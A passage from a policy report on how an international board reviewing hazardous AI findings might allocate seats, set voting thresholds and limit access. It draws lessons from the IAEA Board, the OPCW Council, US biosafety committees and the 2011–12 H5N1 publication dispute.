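Part of the explanation is bargaining power, since an agency for nuclear control needs China as a member. Another part may be that Western states wanted to keep enough votes to block decisions that need a two-thirds majority. In 1985 Belgium defended a plan for a 44-member Board by arguing that it kept the "blocking third", without which no reform had a chance. Belgium does not seem to have said whose third it meant, but the numbers fit the Western states. They had twelve votes, from four designated and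 four elected seats for Western Europe, two for North America, and one each for Japan and Australia. Twelve votes are just enough to block a two-thirds majority on a Board of 34 or 35. Blocking takes thirteen votes on a Board of 36, the size that the reduced African and Middle Eastern request would have created. It takes fifteen on a Board of 44, and the plan Belgium supported gave the same group fifteen.

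This explanation is a reconstruction, and it fits the 1980s better than later years. In 1997 Canada tabled a package for a 41-seat board on which the Western group would have fallen about two votes short. But the explanation would account for why one more seat for China was acceptable while two more for poorer states were not.

In 1999 the General Conference approved an amendment that would raise the Board to 43 members, 18 designated and 25 elected. It takes effect only when two-thirds of member states have accepted it, and 68 of the required 120 had done so by 2025. Acceptances rose by eight between 2017 and 2025, about one a year. The number required rose from 96 in 2007 to 120 in 2025, about 1.3 a year, because the agency keeps gaining members. At those rates, the amendment is getting further from taking effect.

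The share of IAEA members with a seat on the Board has fallen. In a 1983 Board debate, Egypt gave the figures for the first three years.

| Year | Members of the agency | Seats on the Board | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1957 | 60 | 23 | 38% |
| 1963 | 75 | 25 | 33% |
| 1973 | 103 | 34 | 33% |
| 2026 | 182 | 35 | 19% |

An AI treaty might begin with a few signatories and add most of the world later, so its founders would face the same problem. They could set the Board's size as a fraction of the membership, as Spain proposed for the IAEA in 1982, so that seats increase automatically. States would not have to ratify each increase, but the Board may eventually become too large to keep information secret.

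### States that belong to no region

Some IAEA members cannot stand for election to the Board because they belong to none of the eight areas. The area groups decide whom to admit, and the agency's staff cannot overrule them. Kazakhstan circulated a list of 17 such "arealess" states in 2023, and Mayhew counts 12 in 2026.

Kazakhstan spent three decades trying to join the IAEA's Far East group. Shortly before the 2025 General Conference, while still outside the group, it announced that it would run for a Far East seat on the Board against the Philippines, whose turn it apparently was. After negotiations on the conference floor, the group agreed to admit Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan unless someone objected by November, and Kazakhstan joined.

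The 1999 amendment was supposed to end this by requiring a list that places every member in an area. The Board must adopt the list and the Conference must confirm it, each by 90 per cent of those voting. If all 35 governors vote, four can block it. Israel's placement is the most sensitive. In 1998 the Arab Group refused any solution that put Israel in the Middle East and South Asia before a comprehensive peace. When the researcher asked several governments whether even a draft list existed, some said that having one would be too politically sensitive, and others said there were several.

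Regional seats give each region's existing members control over who may compete, even though such seats look like the fair counterweight to seats reserved for technically advanced states. A treaty could avoid this by assigning each state to a region on the day it joins, although Taiwan, as a non-party, would still have no region. Founders could probably agree to this rule at the start, before anyone knows which assignments will matter.

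### The OPCW's industry seats

The Chemical Weapons Convention handles technical standing differently. The conference of all member states elects all 41 members of the Executive Council for two-year terms. Western European and other states have ten seats, Africa and Asia nine each, Latin America and the Caribbean seven, and Eastern Europe five. The last seat alternates between Asia and Latin America and the Caribbean.

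Within each region, some seats normally go to the countries with the most significant chemical industry: five in the Western group, four in Asia, three in Africa, three in Latin America and the Caribbean, and one in Eastern Europe. These make up 16 of the 41 seats, or 39 per cent, close to the 37 per cent of IAEA Board seats that are designated. Each regional group is supposed to identify these countries from published industry data, and may also consider other regional factors.

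An OPCW member with a large chemical industry competes for an Executive Council seat only with other states in its region, and it needs the votes of the whole membership. At the IAEA, the existing Board picks the technically advanced states, so in most years those states help to pick themselves. Since 2015 Iran has complained about the Board's "self-perpetuating, quasi-permanent membership". The OPCW model would resolve most of that complaint, but it may be less attractive to a government that would join an AI treaty only if it could be sure of a seat.

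### How many votes it takes to block a decision

The IAEA Board makes ordinary decisions by a majority of the members present and voting, but it needs two-thirds to approve the budget or change its rules of procedure. Governors usually look for consensus first, a habit diplomats call the Vienna Spirit, but Fyhr notes that votes have become more frequent. The OPCW Council needs two-thirds of all its members to decide matters of substance, so an abstention has the same effect as a vote against.

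| Decision | Votes needed | Votes that block it |
|---|---|---|
| IAEA Board, ordinary question, all 35 voting | 18 | 18 |
| IAEA Board, budget, all 35 voting | 24 | 12 |
| OPCW Council, procedure | 21 of 41 | 21 |
| OPCW Council, matter of substance | 28 of 41 | 14 |
| OPCW Council, stopping a challenge inspection | 31 of 41 | 11 |

If 11 IAEA governors abstain, only 24 votes count and 13 are enough to pass a resolution. If 11 members of the OPCW Executive Council abstain, 28 of the remaining 30 must vote in favour.

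If the states with reserved seats all voted together, they could block a two-thirds decision on either body. They hold 13 votes at the IAEA, where 12 are enough to block, and 16 at the OPCW, where 14 are enough. They rarely have reason to vote together, since they include rivals. In the controller case, the three capable states could not block a decision alone. They would have to persuade nine other governments at the IAEA or eleven at the OPCW, and most of those governments run waterworks of their own.

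The last row of the table gives the vote needed to stop an inspection rather than approve one. The convention's short-notice inspections, called challenge inspections, go ahead unless the Council stops them within twelve hours. To stop one, three-quarters of all Council members must agree that the request is frivolous, abusive or clearly beyond the scope of the treaty. Neither the state that made the request nor the state facing the inspection takes part. If both are on the Council, 39 members can vote, 31 still have to agree, and nine refusals are enough for the inspection to go ahead. By contrast, the draft AI treaty allows no inspection without the consent of both Council members.

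A review board could treat warnings the same way. A notice telling operators to disconnect their controllers would go out after twelve hours unless three-quarters of the members voted to stop it. This rule is easier to adopt than the one discussed earlier, which let only a unanimous board stop a warning, and a spying state would still find it very hard to get enough votes.

The OPCW's rule that interested states stand aside is harder to copy. An inspection request names the accused state, so the Council knows which state to exclude. A state secretly using the controller flaw has no reason to disclose its interest, and the board could not exclude it without knowing about that use. The OPCW has never had to apply its rule.

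### The case for capability seats

Belgium argued in 1956 that an agreement to control a technology is worthless if the countries that have it stay out, and that those countries will not join without a guaranteed voice. China's quick admission to the Board is good evidence for this, and the draft treaty applies the same reasoning to its two founders.

The argument shows that indispensable states can set conditions for joining. It does not show that they should keep a seat for ever, or that the condition has to be a seat. The uranium producers called themselves indispensable, but they stayed in the IAEA after losing their special seats in 1973. Belgium and Portugal, two of the four producers that the Statute had named, won ordinary elections to the Board in 2025 (IAEA, 2025). Niger made the same argument for Africa and the Middle East in 1977 and failed, so it seems to have mattered which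 states were the producers. A review board also needs consent from different governments for different tasks. Keeping the controller recipe secret requires cooperation from every government that has it, while fixing the controllers requires cooperation from every government with a waterworks.

Another argument for these seats is that advanced states understand the danger. This is the most natural reading of the Statute. India, the fiercest critic in 1956, had accepted it by 1969, when its delegate agreed that the agency needed the most advanced states to take part directly and continuously. A governor who has never dealt with a reactor may misjudge a report on one. But no one has satisfactorily answered Egypt's request for proof. When the United States argued in 1977 that technical advancement should count alongside geography, Bangladesh replied that the Americans had found a new definition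 of equitable distribution.

A board can also hire experts, as the IAEA does for its professional staff, and a small country can send a good physicist. States that are not technically advanced often have relevant knowledge too. In the controller case, the three capable states know how the attack works. To decide when to lift the restriction, the board also needs to know how long old pumping stations would take to patch, which an engineer from a country with hundreds of them can tell it.

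Money is the weakest of the three grounds for a seat. In 1977 the United States wanted financial support for the agency to count towards a seat, but it had dropped the idea by 1983. In the 1997 list of indicators, the line on financial contributions carries a question mark because states disagreed on whether to include it. States that pay have a fair claim to some control over spending, but the two-thirds rule for the budget already lets the largest contributors protect themselves if they find enough allies, without giving them extra votes on anything else. The draft AI treaty ties seats to payment completely, since only Council members pay into the regular budget. This makes the Council's control look fair, but it also means that no other state can use its contribution as leverage.

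In 1988 a working group tried to find a neutral formula for allocating seats on the IAEA Board. It tested six bases: number of states, population, nuclear power, research, uranium production and contributions. It concluded that relying on any single factor was futile. People designing a board for AI findings would probably reach the same conclusion sooner, because the factors they would have to weigh are harder to count.

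### Who counts as "most advanced" in AI

The nuclear indicators mostly count things that stay in place. A reactor takes years to build and decades to wear out, so a ranking still holds a year later. The lead in AI models can move from one company to another within months. If the nearest Chinese company is about six months behind its American rivals, as the draft treaty estimates, a one-year designation lasts twice as long as the gap it is meant to reflect.

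The choice of measure hardly matters for the top two places, which would go to the United States and China. Below them, the order depends almost entirely on whether states are ranked by companies that train large models, data centres, researchers or chips. Taiwan would rank near the top on chips but could not take the seat. The 1989 scoring scheme gave suppliers of raw material one point of weight in 31, and an AI scheme written by states with leading laboratories might give chipmakers similarly little weight.

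The leading AI developers are companies, but a designated seat would go to a government, whose officials might know less about a finding than the laboratory that reported it. This weakens the case for designated seats as a source of expertise, but not as a way to secure consent, since only the government can bind the company. Giving companies their own seats would add expertise, but it would also let them vote on their competitors' papers, which would discourage reporting.

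A capability seat also conflicts with the purpose of a treaty to halt AI development. If the ranking were updated, a state could improve its claim to a seat by advancing the technology that the treaty restricts. A ranking fixed at the date of signature would avoid this but would soon be out of date. The Philippine institute saw a similar problem in 1995, when it argued that the ability to build nuclear weapons should not count towards a seat because the agency existed to promote peaceful uses.

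Its own list put an effective regulator first, and included waste storage and radiation protection. An AI board could reserve seats for states that have shown they can protect people, through a working safety institute, secure channels for reports, or a record of getting patches installed. More countries would qualify than could have seats, so the board would still need elections among them, which is close to the OPCW's arrangement. For individual cases, the board could add the country best placed to repair the damage. In the controller case, that is the manufacturer's country. The IAEA Board's rules already allow members without a seat to take part in its work, so an AI board would only have to make the invitation a right.

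### Neither body decides what researchers publish

The IAEA Board recommends a budget and approves safeguards agreements. It also approves the agency's own safety standards, which is the closest it comes to ruling on a publication. The OPCW Council supervises compliance with a ban on weapons. Both see confidential reports, but these mostly concern what a government has done, such as whether Iran could explain the uranium traces at two undeclared sites. If the Board misjudges a case like that, inspectors can go back and governors can vote again, but a board overseeing AI findings could not undo the publication of a hazardous one.

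Meeting five times a year is enough to supervise an inspection programme, but a researcher seeking permission to publish could wait ten weeks for the next meeting. The twelve-hour limit on challenge inspections shows that, at least in theory, a council can act faster when its treaty requires it.

A seat on the IAEA Board gives a state influence, but a seat on a review board could also teach it how to carry out an attack. Enlarging the IAEA Board has at worst made it less efficient, whereas each new reader on a review board increases the risk of a leak. These risks support reserving seats for technically capable states, an argument Belgium had no need to make. A state that could have worked out the controller recipe by itself learns little from reading it, so admitting that state adds less danger than admitting one that could not. But this argument applies only to individual findings. The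 countries able to reproduce a cyberattack may not be those able to reproduce a result in biology, and a board has to fill its seats before it knows which findings it will review.

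## Seats for experts and the public: biosafety committees and the H5N1 papers

Governments hold the seats on the IAEA Board and the OPCW Council. In biology, the people who judge risky research usually serve as individuals, chosen because they understand the work or because they live near the laboratory. American universities have had such committees since the 1970s. In 2011 a national panel of experts advised against publishing two papers on H5N1 bird flu in full, and within four months it reversed most of that advice. This is probably the closest any field has come to testing a review board for hazardous findings.

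### Who sits on a biosafety committee, and why

In 1974 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) set up the Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee to advise on experiments that combine genes from different organisms. Nearly all its first members were scientists. Critics complained that researchers were writing the rules for their own experiments, and in 1978 the government enlarged the committee and set aside about a third of the seats for people who knew about other fields, such as law, ethics or public health. The committee reviewed individual experiments for decades, but in 2019 NIH replaced it with one that advises on new biotechnologies in general.

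In 1976 the city of Cambridge, Massachusetts, was worried about a gene-splicing laboratory planned at Harvard and appointed a group of residents, none of whom worked in the field, to look into it. After several months they recommended letting the research go ahead with safeguards somewhat stricter than NIH's. The panel is the best-known evidence against some scientists' fear that laypeople would ban what they did not understand, though one case proves little about lay panels in general.

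Most review happens in institutional biosafety committees, which universities and hospitals must set up if they take NIH money for work on modified genes. The federal rule, quoted in the University of Kansas Medical Center's *Committee Membership*, requires at least five members who together have the right expertise. At least two must have no other tie to the institution and "represent the interest of the surrounding community". Neighbours have an obvious claim to a seat because they would be among the first to fall ill if a pathogen escaped. They can also reject an experiment without having to work alongside the researcher afterwards.

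The rule sets the number of outsiders rather than their share, so two outsiders hold 40 per cent of the seats on a committee of five but a smaller share on a larger one. The minutes that NIH (2025) published for the committee on its own Bethesda campus list twelve members as present, of whom two (17 per cent) were unaffiliated.

Since 1999, the World Health Organization (WHO) Advisory Committee on Variola Virus Research has reviewed proposals to work with live smallpox virus, which only two laboratories, one American and one Russian, may keep. Its members come from all of WHO's regions, so countries that hold no virus have some say over research in the two that do. The committee only advises, while the World Health Assembly, where every member state has a vote, decides whether to destroy the stocks and has put off the decision many times. Because most people who know enough about smallpox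 to judge a proposal have worked on it themselves, WHO brought in a separate group from outside the field for its major review in 2010.

That arrangement is a useful model for an AI board, because specialists explain what the research requires and other people check whether the specialists have merely convinced themselves of the need. But the smallpox committee's job is easy in one respect, because it watches two known buildings and doing the research anywhere else would be a flagrant breach.

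The United States created the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) in 2004 to advise on dual-use research, meaning research that could be used for good or harm. According to NIH's *National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB)*, which reproduces the charter, the health secretary appoints up to 25 voting members for terms of up to four years. These members serve as individual experts. Officials from at least eight departments and offices also sit on the board but cannot vote. The charter lists "Industry Perspective" and "Public Perspective" among the fields that members may come from, but it does not require a member from either.

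An NIH employee calls the board's meetings, approves their agendas and can adjourn them. NIH also pays for much of the research the board might want to criticise, and it had paid for both bird flu studies.

### Two papers, and advice to withhold the methods

H5N1 bird flu rarely infects people, but in 2011 WHO put the death rate at about 60 per cent of known cases. Until that year nobody knew whether the virus could evolve to spread through the air between mammals. Ron Fouchier's team at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's at the University of Wisconsin each found mutations that let it spread this way between ferrets, which flu researchers use as stand-ins for people. Fouchier sent his paper to *Science* and Kawaoka his to *Nature*.

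In October 2011 the US government asked the NSABB to review both manuscripts. The board recommended releasing the fact that H5N1 could spread this way, an idea hazard in Bostrom's terms, and withholding the list of mutations, a data hazard. NIH announced the advice on 20 December, according to press statements collected in the Institute of Medicine and National Research Council's *Perspectives on Research with H5N1 Avian Influenza* (2013). The board advised the journals to print the general conclusions, explain the public health benefits and the safety precautions, and leave out the methods and details that would let someone repeat the experiments.

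The board could not stop the idea from spreading, because a reporter had described both submissions a month earlier, as Discover's *Should the new flu stay secret or does secrecy kill* noted. It also could not order cuts to the papers. The health department endorsed its recommendations and passed them to the authors and editors, who were free to ignore them.

In January 2012, 22 board members published an explanation of their recommendation, which they said was unanimous and unprecedented in the life sciences. Sixteen of them worked at universities or medical schools, two at foundations, two at contract research organisations and two at companies (GE Healthcare and a maker of diagnostic tests). All 22 gave American addresses. No foreign government or scientist had a vote, although the virus was a danger to every country and one of the two laboratories was in the Netherlands.

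WHO had already raised a different complaint, warning on 30 December that the research must not undermine a framework its member states had adopted in 2011. The framework requires laboratories that receive flu viruses through WHO's network to collaborate with scientists in the countries where the viruses originated and to acknowledge them. WHO said this even though both teams had received their samples before the framework existed. The framework had taken years to negotiate, partly because Indonesia had earlier refused to share its samples.

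### The channel that nobody built

The December advice depended on a US government promise to work on a way to give the full details to people with a legitimate need, because health laboratories needed the list of mutations to watch for them in wild viruses. CIDRAP's *US government urges journals to omit details of two H5N1 studies* (2011) reported the promise on the same day as the advice.

Scientific American's *Call to Censor Bird Flu Studies Draws Fire* reports that the editors of *Nature* and *Science* would not decide about the cuts until they knew how the channel would work. It also quotes John Steinbruner, a security scholar who had studied a very similar scenario about five years earlier and concluded that the government would have to build such a system. An editorial in *Science*, which the blog emptywheel reproduced, also complained that no international arrangement gave access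 to people who needed to know.

The channel still did not exist in late March, when the NSABB met again. The board wrote in its *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) that the need for one had "never been more apparent" and that many of the obstacles were legal. A more basic problem was that nobody had agreed who the recipients would be. The obvious candidates were vaccine makers, health ministries preparing for a pandemic, and surveillance laboratories in countries where H5N1 circulates among poultry. Most were foreign, so the US government would have had to say which governments and laboratories it trusted with the mutations and explain its choices to those it left out. A long list would also have made a leak more likely.

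On 20 January flu scientists, including both lead authors, announced a voluntary 60-day pause on experiments that make H5N1 more transmissible in mammals. NIH and other US agencies said they would observe it too.

### The WHO consultation of February 2012

WHO held a two-day technical consultation in Geneva on 16 and 17 February. It invited only people who were directly involved in the studies or had knowledge of them, according to its announcement, reproduced in the Center for Vaccine Ethics and Policy's *WHO* (2012). Twenty-two experts attended, according to CIDRAP's *WHO H5N1 study group extends moratorium, calls for full publication* (2012). The group included Fouchier and Kawaoka, the US institute that had funded them, and one member of the NSABB.

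The participants agreed to extend the pause on research with the laboratory-made viruses and to publish both papers in full later. They preferred this delay to publishing partial papers, as dvm360's *WHO* (2012) reported. They also agreed that research on how H5N1 spreads was too important to stop, according to The Poultry Site's *Consensus Reached over H5N1 Research at WHO Meeting* (2012).

The Geneva group had different members from the NSABB and better evidence, so it is unclear from this case how much either difference affected the result. The group included the authors and their funder, who had every reason to want the work published, and a meeting that invites people because they are involved will tend to favour the research. But the authors also presented unpublished data and clarified several points about what their viruses could do, which the NSABB had not heard in the autumn.

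Seton Hall University's *The WHO Meeting on Controversial H5N1 Research* predicted that the next stage would be "far more political" because it would have to settle who takes part and how a wider group with more varied opinions would make decisions. No one had settled these questions for the two papers. WHO's panel had no authority over the journals or the NSABB, and the NSABB had none over WHO.

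### The votes of March 2012

Both authors revised their manuscripts, and the US government called the NSABB back for a closed session on 29 and 30 March. Members questioned the authors, heard from flu specialists, journal editors and security experts, some from abroad, and received a classified briefing. They voted unanimously to recommend publishing Kawaoka's paper in full. They voted 12 to 6 to recommend publishing the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's paper after further revision.

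The majority concluded that the data were not "immediately enabling". They interpreted the revised papers as showing that the mutations did not produce a virus that was both highly lethal and able to spread between ferrets through the air. They also gave weight to new information suggesting that knowing the mutations could help surveillance, and they worried that other countries would think the United States was withholding information useful for public health.

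The minority read the same paper and thought Fouchier's viruses did spread through the air and appeared as dangerous as the strain they came from. Kawaoka's work troubled them less because he had used less virulent strains. They doubted that surveillance systems could soon make much use of the mutations, and thought that looking for them might distract from more important changes in nature.

Twelve of 18 members voted to publish the Dutch paper. That is exactly two-thirds, so one more vote against would have blocked publication under a two-thirds rule. The OPCW Council requires two-thirds of all members, not just of those voting. If the 22 who signed in January still made up the whole board, that rule would have required 15 votes, and publication would have failed by three.

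The missing channel probably also influenced the vote. In December the board could recommend sharing the details only with surveillance laboratories because it expected a channel for doing so. By March members had to choose between letting everyone read the details and withholding them even from those laboratories. Both the majority and the minority urged the government to build the channel for the next case.

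### The Dutch export licence

Only the Dutch government made a binding decision. It held that sending the revised manuscript to *Science*, in Washington, would export sensitive technology under the European Union's rules on dual-use goods, so Fouchier needed a licence. He objected that the rules exempt basic research, but he applied in April 2012 and the government granted the licence within days. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May, and *Science* published Fouchier's in June.

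Erasmus Medical Center challenged the licence requirement in court on principle. A Dutch judge upheld it in 2013, but an appeal court set that ruling aside in 2015 without deciding whether the requirement had been lawful.

| Date | Body | Advice or decision |
|---|---|---|
| December 2011 | NSABB, unanimous | Publish the conclusions of both papers without the methods |
| February 2012 | WHO consultation, 22 experts | Publish both in full after a delay |
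| March 2012 | NSABB, unanimous on Kawaoka and 12 to 6 on Fouchier | Publish both, after further revision of Fouchier's |
| April 2012 | Dutch government | Licence to send Fouchier's paper abroad |

The Dutch licence is an awkward precedent for an international review board. Even if a treaty gave the board the final decision, customs officers and licensing offices would still enforce national export laws. If the board told a laboratory in Rotterdam to send the controller recipe to a manufacturer in Asia, the laboratory might break Dutch law by obeying. The treaty would need to oblige members to license any transfer the board orders.

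### The American rules since 2024

Begley and Morgan (2014) reported that in July 2014, two years after the vote, officials dismissed 11 of the NSABB's 23 members by email, and that two of those dismissed said the notice came without warning. The dismissals show how little protection members had, though not that the government was punishing them for their advice.

NIH's page for the board now lists five voting members, one of whom works for a company, and eleven non-voting officials. Three voting members make a quorum. The page lists no meeting since November 2024 and no renewal of the two-year charter that officials filed in April 2024. Even in a normal year, the government expected to spend only about $147,000 on the board, plus a fifth of one employee's time.

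The rules the board helped shape are also gone. The government issued a new policy on dual-use research and enhanced pathogens in 2024, but a presidential order overrode much of it in May 2025. The following month, NIH's *Implementation Update* (2025) described how the agency would end or suspend funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research", which makes a pathogen more harmful or more transmissible. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), dated 20 July, formally replaced the 2024 policy. It bans federal funding for such research and gives the NSABB no task.

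A new "independent third-party review body" is to examine borderline proposals before an agency funds them. The rules don't fully guarantee its independence, since the agencies that pay for the research set it up. Its members are officials and experts in fields from microbiology and cybersecurity to law enforcement and ethics, with no seats for the public. The body must provide its members' names and confirm that they have no conflicts of interest, though the policy doesn't specify to whom. It should normally finish a review within 90 days, or within 30 if the case is urgent.

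Each university that proposes such work also needs a review group of at least five people with relevant expertise, but the policy only encourages universities to include local residents. By contrast, the public is guaranteed seats on biosafety committees, which deal with the risk of accidents rather than misuse. NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026), which was open for comment until 19 October, proposes keeping the two unaffiliated members on every biosafety committee, giving them votes, and extending the committees' remit from modified genes to most biohazards.

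A lab accident threatens the neighbours first, while a published recipe for a dangerous virus threatens everyone, so a resident of Madison has no better claim to speak for those at risk than a resident of Lagos. That is a reason to choose public members differently, but the policy makes them optional instead.

The new policy does little to restrict publication. Researchers must describe their precautions if a journal asks, and editors "could consider" stricter review. The policy is enforced through grants, which can be withheld for up to five years. The American Society for Microbiology objected that the banned categories are too broad and will weaken the response to outbreaks, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*.

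An AI board could borrow the policy's system of random audits. Under the policy, researchers must state in writing whether their project falls under the rules, and the review body may randomly audit up to 25 per cent of the statements in which they answer no. If an AI laboratory wrongly declared four hazardous papers harmless, a board auditing at the full rate would have about a 68 per cent chance (1 − 0.75⁴) of checking at least one of them. The board would not have to read every paper, which is an important advantage if most AI papers are harmless.

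### How well local committees work

There is little evidence on how well biosafety committees work, and most of it comes from minutes and rosters. These records show who attended and what they approved, but rarely whether anyone caught a dangerous proposal. A committee that approves everything may be lax, or it may have received only safe proposals.

Oversight of the bird flu studies had mixed results. The NSABB found that both teams had worked under rigorous safety conditions, with inspections by federal agencies in addition to local oversight. But both projects reached the manuscript stage before anyone seriously considered whether the results should be published, and the board complained that reviewers ought to spot such problems early in the research. Local reviewers seem to have been reasonably good at preventing the virus from escaping, but they were not looking for risks from releasing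 the information.

Committee members also review their own colleagues' proposals. Under NIH's draft, members may not take part in approving a project that they work on, have a financial interest in, or have any other conflict over, except to answer questions. Virginia Tech's *Policy Addressing Conflict of Interest* gives further examples, such as members whose own work may compete with the proposal. UW–Madison, Kawaoka's university, has a similar rule and trains all committee members before their first review. But these rules don't clearly cover the ordinary case in which a biologist reviews a proposal from a colleague who will soon review hers.

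Outside members are supposed to correct for that, though they may not stay outsiders for long. At Madison, public members have no fixed term. A member who has served with the same scientists for ten years may know much more about the work and be less inclined to vote against it.

Under the draft, a member who has stepped aside still counts towards the quorum. If three members of a five-person committee attend and one steps aside, two people can approve the project, and both may be the applicant's colleagues. The NSABB's charter excludes such members from the quorum.

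At the federal level, the problem has been secrecy about the reviewers. *High Risk Research* (2026), from GAO, which audits the government for Congress, found that the health department does not always publish key information about its risk reviews. GAO had recommended in 2023 that the department disclose the composition and expertise of the people who review the riskiest proposals, but it had not done so by December 2025. U.S. Right to Know's *NIH committee green-lighted Wuhan coronavirus experiments despite concerns, emails show* describes NIH scientists who debated stricter scrutiny of one proposal by email in 2016, then let it through on assumptions they did not check. The publisher is a campaign group with a hostile reading of the emails. Still, NIH scientists were informally reviewing work that NIH might fund, and outsiders learned the details only years later.

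NIH's draft would make the local committees much more open. Institutions now send their rosters to NIH, and the public must request incident reports under the Freedom of Information Act. According to a summary published with the draft (NIH, 2026), institutions would have to post rosters and all incident reports on their websites. The draft would also require them to post minutes. ABSA International (2026), the association of biosafety professionals, asked NIH to go further by empowering the committees and making them more professional.

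The draft would also let a single member approve some low-risk experiments on the committee's behalf, which the current rules forbid. This would save time, but if that member is a staff scientist, the two outsiders would have no vote on those experiments. An AI board that let its technical staff decide on routine papers would face the same trade-off, though it could still give outsiders some say by letting any member call for a full vote on a paper.

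### Company scientists on an AI board

The NSABB could find people who understood the H5N1 papers and had no stake in them, because knowledge about flu is spread across universities, hospitals and government laboratories in many countries. An AI board would lack this advantage. Much of the knowledge about the most capable AI models is held by a handful of companies, and a scientist at one of them either works for the company that made a finding or competes with it.

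If the board copied the broad form of the biosafety rule on conflicts of interest, it would exclude company scientists from most of the votes where they would be most useful. If a seven-person panel included two company scientists and both stepped aside, five members would remain, the smallest full panel that the NeurIPS proposal allows for offensive cyber material. If four of the seven came from companies, only three would remain. So the broad rule works only if company scientists are a small minority.

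If they vote anyway, the result might resemble the one in Geneva, where the authors and their funder sat among the experts and the group favoured full publication. In the controller case, a scientist from a rival laboratory might also vote for delay to keep a competitor from looking good, or for publication to make the competitor's model look dangerous.

Fouchier and Kawaoka had no vote at the March 2012 meeting, but they revised their papers, answered questions and supplied unpublished data, and the board changed its advice. An AI board might do better to hear from company scientists in the same way and have them leave before the vote. This arrangement would be weaker for AI, because outsiders could check the flu researchers' claims against the data, whereas a claim about an unreleased model may be impossible to check without access to the model. The board would need technical staff with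 that access, or it would have to rely on the company's account.

A seat for a company is easier to defend when the company will have to repair the damage. The controller manufacturer knows how long a patch takes and has no rival's paper to suppress. But it wants to delay public embarrassment, so it could advise on the timetable without voting on it.

### What else carries over to AI findings

Need-to-know sharing should be easier for some AI findings than it was for H5N1. A flu virus can't be patched, so almost any health laboratory had some claim to know the mutations. In the controller case, one company needs the full method and the operators need only a warning, so a board could agree on the short list of recipients in a day. A general method for removing the safeguards from many models would be harder to share this way, because every developer would need it. Before the first case arrives,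 the board could draw up standing lists for foreseeable kinds of finding, with contacts and legal permissions ready. For H5N1, the US government tried to do this after the manuscripts were finished and ran out of time.

An AI board will probably have less time. Misusing Fouchier's paper required a laboratory, a sample of virus and considerable skill, while using the controller recipe requires a cheap change to a model that anyone can get. The majority's test in March, whether the data were immediately enabling, would cover a larger share of AI findings than of biology papers, so a board that copied it might restrict more than the NSABB did. About eight months passed between the request for review and the publication of Fouchier's paper. That is longer than the estimated American lead over China in AI, so a rival could have a finding before a board working at that speed ruled on it.

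American biosafety rules are also poorly suited to restricting AI findings, because they work mostly through grants. According to the July 2026 policy, stopping privately funded research would take new legislation, and the leading AI companies do not depend on federal grants. The policy also mostly exempts purely computational work, including software that designs novel organisms. Under the 2024 policy, the government had asked the NSABB to study how to limit the risks of such computational models and of published results about them. That was the closest the United States came to giving an expert board of this kind a say over AI findings, and NIH's page lists no report from the study.

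The case for public seats also applies to AI, but the danger is not confined to people living near a laboratory. A flaw in a controller endangers people in every town that uses one, so the equivalent of a local resident is someone who works in an affected service, such as a waterworks engineer or a hospital manager, preferably from a country with no leading laboratory. These members would gain nothing in their careers from publication.

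A board has to decide technical questions, namely whether a method works and how hard it would be to copy, and also how much risk to accept for the sake of a benefit, which is not a technical question. The NSABB's standard, which allows secrecy where "no amount of potential benefits" could justify the risks, leaves that second judgement open. Experts could read the full finding and report on the technical questions, and public members could vote on a summary without seeing the recipe. This would address the usual objection to public members, that every added reader is another possible leak and that laypeople could not follow the recipe anyway.

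Public members would depend on the experts for an honest summary. In March 2012 a single summary would have misled them, because 12 board members thought the Dutch data would not immediately enable misuse and 6 disagreed. Public members would need both opinions in writing, with the reasons for each.

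## Levels of access among states

A review board could let its public members vote on a summary while its experts read the full finding, and it could likewise give some governments more detail than others. An access level is a class of recipients entitled to the same amount of detail about a finding. Access levels let a board warn many states while showing the dangerous part to very few. A treaty like the one proposed in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would need a similar system, since Scher and his co-authors list leaks of sensitive information through verification among its drawbacks.

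### What each level contains

In the controller case, the levels might look like this.

| Level | What a recipient gets | Likely recipients |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | The change to the model and how to use it against the controller | The manufacturer and the board's own technical reviewers |
| Defensive summary | Which controllers are at risk, and advice to disconnect them | Governments and operators in the hundred states that use them |
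| Notice | Word that the board holds a finding about industrial equipment, and whom to ask | Member states that use none of these controllers |
| Nothing | No information | Everyone else |

The notice matters because a government can't ask for more detail or object to a decision it doesn't know about. The notice should name a broad class of equipment but no manufacturer, to help attackers as little as possible.

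A board also needs a criterion for assigning states to levels. The traditional one is trust. Under a 1958 agreement, the United States and the United Kingdom can exchange classified information about nuclear weapons, and according to the US Department of Energy (2017), this lets them study in depth sensitive questions about dismantling warheads. But the states a government trusts are not always the ones in danger. If an American laboratory found the controller flaw and the US government shared it with its most trusted allies first, a waterworks in Leeds might hear of it long before one in Lagos that runs the same equipment.

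If access depended on exposure to the danger, Leeds and Lagos would have the same access. Exposure is a strong reason to share the defensive summary but a weak reason to share the full method, because a waterworks that has read the method still can't write the patch.

"Ability to act" can mean at least two things, which are easily confused. The manufacturer can repair the controllers. The three capable states have the skills to carry out the attack, so they can judge whether the finding is genuine. A rule that sends the full method to "states with the relevant expertise" would therefore send it to the most likely attackers and might leave out the manufacturer's country.

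Access based on contribution would give more detail to states that supply more findings. This encourages reporting, and the supplier already knows its own finding. As a general rule, however, a country with many laboratories would receive other countries' attack methods in return for its reports.

A board could give the summary of a finding to states exposed to the hazard, and the method to states able to repair the flaw. It would consider trust only when a state qualifies for the method but seems likely to leak it.

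### The arithmetic of a small circle

The usual argument for giving the full method to only a few states is that each additional recipient makes a leak more likely. If each of *n* recipients has a leak rate of *p*, the chance of a leak is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which is the general form of the earlier calculation. One more recipient raises that chance by *p*(1 − *p*)ⁿ. The table assumes a leak rate of 2 per cent, double the rate in the earlier example. Its group sizes match the draft treaty's Executive Council, the UN Security Council, the IAEA Board and the membership of the United Nations.

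| Recipients | Chance of a leak | Added by one more recipient |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4% | 1.9 points |
| 15 | 26% | 1.5 points |
| 35 | 51% | 1.0 point |
| 193 | 98% | 0.04 points |

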